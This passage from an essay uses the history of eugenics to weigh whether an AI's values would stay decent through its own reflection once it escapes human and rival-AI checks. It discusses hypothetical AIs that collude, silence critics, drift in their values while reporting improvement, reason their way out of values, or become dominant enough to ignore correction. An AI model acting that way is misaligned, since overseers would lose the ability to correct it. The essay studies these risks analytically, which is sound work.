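The most promising reply is that there will be many AIs, so none will be alone. If one misreads its goal, the others may notice and, unlike a simulated critic or an old book, might be able to stop it. Britain rejected eugenic sterilization while other countries adopted it, and having many AIs might preserve the same kind of disagreement.

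AIs can check one another only if they make different mistakes. Many are trained on similar text with similar methods, and the values that models from different companies wrote for themselves overlapped considerably. Eugenics spread across dozens of formally independent governments that drew on the same science.

The AIs would also need a reason to object. Rivals watch for threats to themselves and may not care about harm to anyone else. American unions checked the power of employers, but they also helped shut out immigrants. Several AIs could likewise keep one another honest in their own disputes while agreeing on an interpretation of their goals that left people out.

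Finally, the AIs would have to stay roughly equal in strength. While all of them are weak, people can use one to examine another and act on what it finds. If one AI becomes much stronger than the rest, or if several join together, they can ignore the others' objections, much as Britain's refusal to pass a sterilization law did not protect patients in Germany.

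## What the record supports in optimistic arguments about AI

If an AI became strong enough to ignore both people and rival AIs, its values would stay decent only if it kept them that way itself. Some people find this less alarming than it sounds, because human beings have been through several upheavals in their picture of the world and still, on the whole, care about one another. This optimistic reading of the human record has four steps:

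1. People's picture of the world has changed radically, for example when Darwin placed human beings among the animals.
2. Their decent values survived these changes, or recovered after a lapse such as eugenics.
3. An AI's learning resembles human learning in the respects that matter.
4. So an AI's values would probably survive a radical change in its picture of the world too.

The first premise is hard to dispute. The second is truer of societies over several generations than of individuals. An AI reflecting alone is not a society, so the third is harder to defend.

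### Where the argument comes from

This version is a reconstruction, and the writers whose views are closest to it claim less. The alignment researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope supplied much of the third premise in *Humans provide an untapped wealth of evidence about alignment* (2022). They thought researchers were theorizing about idealized agents and neglecting humans, the generally intelligent beings they could actually study. Evolution produced a learning process, and each person's values grow out of that process and their experience rather than being written into the genome. No gene could specify a particular daughter, yet parents come to love their daughters and still love them after learning that they are made of atoms. Turner and Pope want researchers to find the mechanisms behind such values and use what they learn to build AIs.

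That is a research proposal, not a prediction that an AI left alone would keep its values, and it does not cover eugenics. One objection is that people are decent mainly to others of similar power and treat animals much worse. A defender can answer that some people do care about animals, and that most parents love children who are entirely in their power. A defender can also argue that understanding how people come to care about others might help engineers build AI that cares more reliably than people do, just as engineers who understood wings built aircraft that can lift a ton, which no bird can.

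For eugenics, this approach would mean asking why Lionel Penrose and Ronald Fisher disagreed so completely about sterilization, even though they held the same chair and knew the same genetics. A good answer might help someone design an AI. But it would probably have to include Penrose's Quaker family and his medical work, so the mechanism may depend partly on other people.

The other argument comes from *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest post for the research organization Forethought by Bentham's Bulldog (2026), the pen name of the blogger Matthew Adelstein. He wants people eventually to hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs whose values change through moral reflection. Among other conditions, the AIs would first need to show strong evidence that they were not scheming, skill at philosophy, and a record of good decisions when less was at stake.

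The post does not mention eugenics, and it takes a gloomy view of human history. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that almost every past society committed grave moral wrongs, so it would be suspicious if ours were an exception. He doubts that advice from AIs would be enough, because people tend to ignore moral arguments when acting on them would be too demanding. He is optimistic about AIs instead, because developers can deliberately make them virtuous, whereas evolution did not select humans for virtue.

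His argument therefore depends on reflection working better in AIs than it has in people. In a sequel, *Can AI do philosophy?*, he gives about a 60 percent chance that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. He also concedes that reflection might only make mistaken starting points more coherent. This happened when eugenicists learned about healthy carriers and proposed screening them too.

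### Societies with dissenters

All the evidence for the second premise comes from societies in which people disagreed. As Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues point out, even the early geneticists were "far from unanimous" about eugenics. A British eugenicist in 1931 could hardly have reflected on his values in isolation, because Labour MPs and Catholic priests kept objecting to eugenics. Such a society's later rejection of eugenics does not show what reflection alone would have done, just as a patient's recovery after taking two drugs does not show what either drug alone would have done.

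Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, find a similar gap in research on moral progress generally. They examine the claim that moral reasoning causes progress directly, meaning that enough people reason their way to better beliefs to change a whole society. (Reasoning would be an indirect cause if a few people reasoned and the rest followed out of conformity or because the law changed.) In one experiment that supporters of the claim cite, changing the order in which people read two moral dilemmas shifted their ratings by about half a point on a seven-point scale, a much smaller change than going from defending slavery to opposing it.

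To use a historical example as evidence that better knowledge improved people's values, a historian would have to show that both changes happened in the same individuals, that the knowledge came first, and that nothing else caused both.

Eugenics mostly fails the first of these tests. Over the twentieth century, knowledge of genetics improved and support for eugenics fell. But the political scientist Diane Paul (2001), in *A Statistical Viewpoint on the Testing of Historical Hypotheses*, points out that the scientists who made the relevant discoveries were enthusiastic about eugenics. In 1908 G. H. Hardy and Wilhelm Weinberg independently published the principle that lets geneticists calculate how many healthy people carry a recessive defect. By 1917 geneticists had worked out what this meant for eugenics.

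As far as Paul can tell, no committed eugenicist gave up eugenics because of the principle. Herbert Jennings, who did much to explain it to the public, still wrote that "every case saved is a gain." In the 1920s most people took it as a reason to look for the hidden carriers, but by the 1970s it seemed to prove that eugenics was futile. Since the mathematics was the same, Paul concludes that people's values had changed.

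Henry Goddard and Carl Brigham were unusual among eugenicists in partly changing their minds. But a society can also recover when newcomers replace the believers, as Lionel Penrose replaced Ronald Fisher. A dominant AI would have no successors unless it chose to create them, and it could create ones that agreed with it.

### How much the end of eugenics proves

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how little we can learn from the mere fact that eugenics ended. Someone might find it equally plausible that the believers' own reflection would have been enough to end it and that outside checks were necessary, and so give each hypothesis a probability of 0.5.

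Eugenics was likely to end on either hypothesis, since believers were reflecting and outside checks existed too. Say that the probability was 0.9 if reflection was enough and 0.8 if outside checks were necessary. The probability that reflection was enough is then

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.53.

The fact that eugenics ended barely changes the probability that internal reflection was enough to end it. Where and when it ended is more informative. Britain's health minister accepted the case for sterilization but shelved the proposal because of opposition. Programs in Sweden and Japan lasted for decades under broad political agreement. If this pattern is three times as likely when outside checks are necessary as when reflection is enough, the probability that reflection was enough falls to 0.9 / (0.9 + 3 × 0.8), or 0.27.

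| Starting probability that reflection was enough | After learning that eugenics ended | After also learning where and when |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.60 |

The factor of three is a judgment, and some of the evidence favors the other hypothesis. In Sweden, for example, coercion declined without a new law. California's program collapsed during a reorganization, which fits neither hypothesis well and so should hardly count.

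Applying the factor once for each of the three countries would exaggerate the evidence. Paul warns that the national movements were not independent, because British eugenics influenced the American movement, which influenced the German one. Treating them as independent would raise the factor to 27 and lower the probability to 0.04.

The figure of 0.27 is also about human believers. To apply it to an AI we need the third premise, and if that has an even chance of being true, the probability that both hold is only about 0.14. An AI's values might still survive for another reason, such as good training, but then our confidence would not be based on the human record.

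### What an AI would have to share with people

The third premise is more plausible for language models than for most machines, because they learn many human judgments from their training data. Whether this resemblance to humans is the relevant one depends on what keeps human values from drifting.

*Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), an essay on machine learning and neuroscience, proposes that human values are mainly social in origin. In a later essay, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope contrasts humans, who also teach one another, with species in which each generation's learning is lost when it dies and only genes carry information forward. The values that survived Darwin's theory therefore did so among parents, teachers, churches and courts that kept passing them on and enforcing them.

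An AI could learn the content of those values without living among people who uphold them. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues observe in *AI alignment is a human problem* that AI systems remain unconstrained by social norms and institutions. A model can learn from novels that people lose friends by being cruel, but it has no friends of its own. Developers can now supply some of the missing pressure by retraining the model. Nobody could do this with a dominant AI, and the human record contains no example of values surviving for long without such pressure.

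### Judging the past by the winners' values

The second premise, that values "recovered," assumes that the later values are better. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) explains in *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?* why we can't take this for granted. He imagines a culture's values as 26 settings, each between −1 and +1, that drift at random. People endorse whatever settings they currently have, so earlier ones look worse to them and history looks like progress.

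In an invented example, respect for people's own decisions about having children stands at 0.2 in 1880, −0.5 in 1930 and 0.6 in 2000. Someone in 2000 is 0.4 away from the values of 1880 and 1.1 away from those of 1930, so she sees a lapse and then a recovery. Someone in 1930 sees progress since 1880 and, if he could look ahead, would see the later change as the lapse.

An AI whose values had drifted would likewise compare its old values with its new ones, prefer the new ones, and sincerely report that it had improved. This report would be almost no evidence that its values had improved, because the AI would make it either way.

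Schwitzgebel suggests a way to test whether history tends toward better values. If it does, societies should find some values hard to abandon once they have them, and societies that start with very different values should move in the same direction. The history of eugenics after the Second World War does not fit this prediction neatly. In 1952 the German geneticist Hans Nachtsheim tried to revive the Nazi sterilization law. In the 1950s and 1960s eminent scientists, including Francis Crick and Linus Pauling, argued that society urgently needed to stop leaving reproduction to individual choice. According to Paul, some observers thought eugenics was becoming fashionable again.

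By the mid-1970s eugenics was in disrepute, which Paul attributes mainly to the civil rights, antiwar, patients' rights and women's movements. The half century since is some evidence that respect for reproductive choice is hard to abandon. But Schwitzgebel acknowledges that even random trends can last for decades.

We can still judge the rejection of eugenics to be more than a change of fashion. *Vindicating moral progress* (2021), an article on the American Philosophical Association's blog, notes that nihilists and extreme relativists may be unable to judge moral progress, but that most people are neither. They can use the moral standards they already accept. Some objections to eugenics are also as old as the policies. Governor Pennypacker called sterilization cruel in 1905, and George Mallory demanded his daughter back from a Virginia institution while eugenics was still gaining support.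 We can be more confident that eugenics was wrong than that societies tend to discover such wrongs.

### What the optimist gets right

Repair did happen, and pessimists should acknowledge it. Governments repealed eugenics laws, and some compensated survivors. But the calculation already includes this evidence, which raised the probability only from 0.50 to 0.53. The repair also took decades, and critics and victims could keep working at it because most eugenicists never had the power to silence them permanently, as a dominant AI would.

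A better argument for optimism is that critics of eugenics appealed to values its believers still held. Pennypacker appealed to the state's duty to protect the helpless. Hyacinth Morgan, by asking about hemophilia in royal families, appealed to eugenicists' own concern about hereditary disease. The people who needed correcting therefore already had much of what the repair required, and an AI trained on human writing will probably retain a good deal of it too.

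This argument is right about which values survived, and their survival helps explain why outside criticism persuaded anyone. But eugenicists held these values for decades without applying them to people in institutions. A person who reflects on a conflict between a strong conviction and a faint unease may resolve it by dropping the unease. Somebody usually had to keep pressing the point, and an AI that only simulated its critics could stop them at any time.

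Optimists can also argue that a better reasoner would make fewer of the factual errors that eugenics depended on, and they are probably right. A capable AI could compare Charles Davenport's tables with his theory in minutes and find the exceptions that David Heron found. A voter who relied on that AI might never have come to fear people labeled "feebleminded."

But many sterilizations in California and Japan were based on a judgment about who was fit to be a parent, so they did not depend on those errors. People can also use skill for the wrong aim, as Fisher did when he correctly calculated how much sterilization would achieve.

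### Handing decisions to a better reasoner

Fisher is also a problem for a plan that Bentham's Bulldog credits to the researcher Carl Shulman and considers perhaps the most promising. Developers would train several AIs to reason in different ways, test them on questions with checkable answers in fields such as mathematics and forecasting, and trust the best performer on questions whose answers nobody can check. A committee using this method to choose among British scientists in 1930 might well have chosen Fisher. He is only one example, so he does not refute the plan, and Bentham's Bulldog grants that answering moral questions correctly may depend on starting with the right intuitions.

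He also proposes that philosophers grade AIs on how well they reason, whatever they conclude, and that the best AIs then grade the next generation. Karl Pearson and Heron would have earned high marks despite their support for eugenics. An examiner could have supported it too, since John MacEachran, who signed Leilani Muir's sterilization order, was a philosophy professor.

Bentham's Bulldog compares giving people a veto over a wise AI to giving a beginner a veto over the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. The comparison works if everyone has the same goal, such as winning the game. But a woman who refuses to be sterilized has an interest that the surgeon may have left out of his decision, and her veto protects it even if he knows more than she does about everything else.

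His proposal includes some outside checks. He wants any early handoff to be reversible through a legal process, and suggests governments might act only on plans that AIs from several companies agreed on, with investigators watching for collusion. Forethought's notes on an interview with him list reversibility as a topic for debate, with the alternative being to "tie ourselves to the mast."

The history of eugenics supports keeping the handoff of decisions to AIs reversible, because the most effective critics were those who could overrule the people in charge. However, the optimistic argument also includes the prediction that AIs will eventually become so superior that people drop out of important decisions. Repairing drifted values would then depend entirely on the AIs' own reflection.

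### Reflection on where values come from

Reflection can also turn an agent against values it ought to keep. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines arguments that undermine a value by explaining its origin. It describes someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that he took a pill designed to make him believe it. The belief could still be true, but he no longer has a good reason to hold it. According to debunking arguments, natural selection is like that pill because it gave people values that helped their ancestors reproduce, whether or not those values were correct.

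Philosophers have used evolutionary explanations to argue against selfishness, retribution and favoring our own species. A eugenicist could have used the same kind of argument to dismiss either his pity for the weak or his contempt for outsiders as a relic of life in small bands. He could not have decided which to give up from the evolutionary explanation alone.

An AI has an extra reason to ask where its values came from, because it can know that people chose them. Those people are products of evolution too, and people often shape others' values for reasons that have little to do with truth. Dale and Saad think it would be very hard to keep a highly capable AI from encountering arguments that cast doubt on values because of their origins, and dangerous to train it to accept them all. If it learned to reject prejudice against other species because the prejudice came from tribalism, it might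 go on to reject the importance of friends and family for the same reason. An AI that wanted easier goals might even seek out arguments that would lead it to adopt such goals.

They conclude that it is safer for an AI to change its values too little than too much, because responding badly to a debunking argument could make a safe AI dangerous, while responding well would not make a dangerous AI safe. If an AI changes its values too little, human overseers could correct the mistakes it missed.

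Bentham's Bulldog, by contrast, fears that AIs will lock in today's moral errors. Fred Butler's lifelong defense of sterilization shows that this fear is reasonable. An AI that resists changing its values is only as good as those values and the people able to correct it. Dale and Saad's caution seems wiser for a system that people can still correct, because its mistakes need not be permanent, but both approaches are risky for a dominant AI.

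Dale and Saad also suggest giving power to a parliament of AIs with very different outlooks, which could act only if a majority, or perhaps every member, agreed. To test this, researchers might have three copies of a model play a utilitarian, a believer in strict moral duties and a defender of common sense. After seeing invented evidence that debunks the belief that premature death is bad, the copies would vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person does not exist. If the vote had to be unanimous, a single refusal would block the killing.

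A parliament like this would probably stop an idea that appealed to only one outlook. But eugenics appealed to socialists, conservatives and liberals, and Japan's legislators passed their eugenic law unanimously. The design also depends on inaction being fairly safe, which Dale and Saad admit is false in some settings, such as driving on a highway. Inaction was not safe for everyone in Britain either, because Parliament's refusal to legalize sterilization left thousands of people confined.

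### Weak points in the pessimist's case

Pessimists rely heavily on eugenics, which historians study because it went wrong. Most people continued to love their children and condemn murder after Darwin, but few historians write about that. Someone who thought about joining the movement in 1910 and decided against it would not appear in a history of eugenicists either.

Paul calls this *ascertainment bias*, a distortion caused by how cases come to our attention. Adding more famous eugenicists to the sample would not fix it. Heron had found the same fault in eugenic research that included only families with at least one "defective" child.

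There is also no clean counterfactual, because nobody can rerun the twentieth century with the eugenicists isolated from their critics. Even Sweden, which had little organized opposition, faced some outside criticism. The tests that Rehren and Blunden apply to moral reasoning are just as hard for outside pressure to pass, because critics sometimes join a change already under way.

The result also depends on what counts as the end of eugenics, and choosing the date after seeing the evidence can favor either side. The historian Nils Roll-Hansen, who gives science much of the credit, argues that discoveries can take a long time to affect practice. If he is right, the work of Hardy and Weinberg may have had more influence than the dates suggest.

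Finally, the groups that outlasted eugenics wrote its history. Paul notes that geneticists have an incentive to say that genetics ended eugenics, because that claim makes their profession look trustworthy. Churches and political movements have a similar incentive to credit themselves. Most people who were sterilized left no account, so nobody knows how many objected at the time or what became of their objections.

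Someone who takes these doubts seriously might reduce the factor in the calculation from 3 to 1.5. The probability that reflection was enough would then be 0.43.
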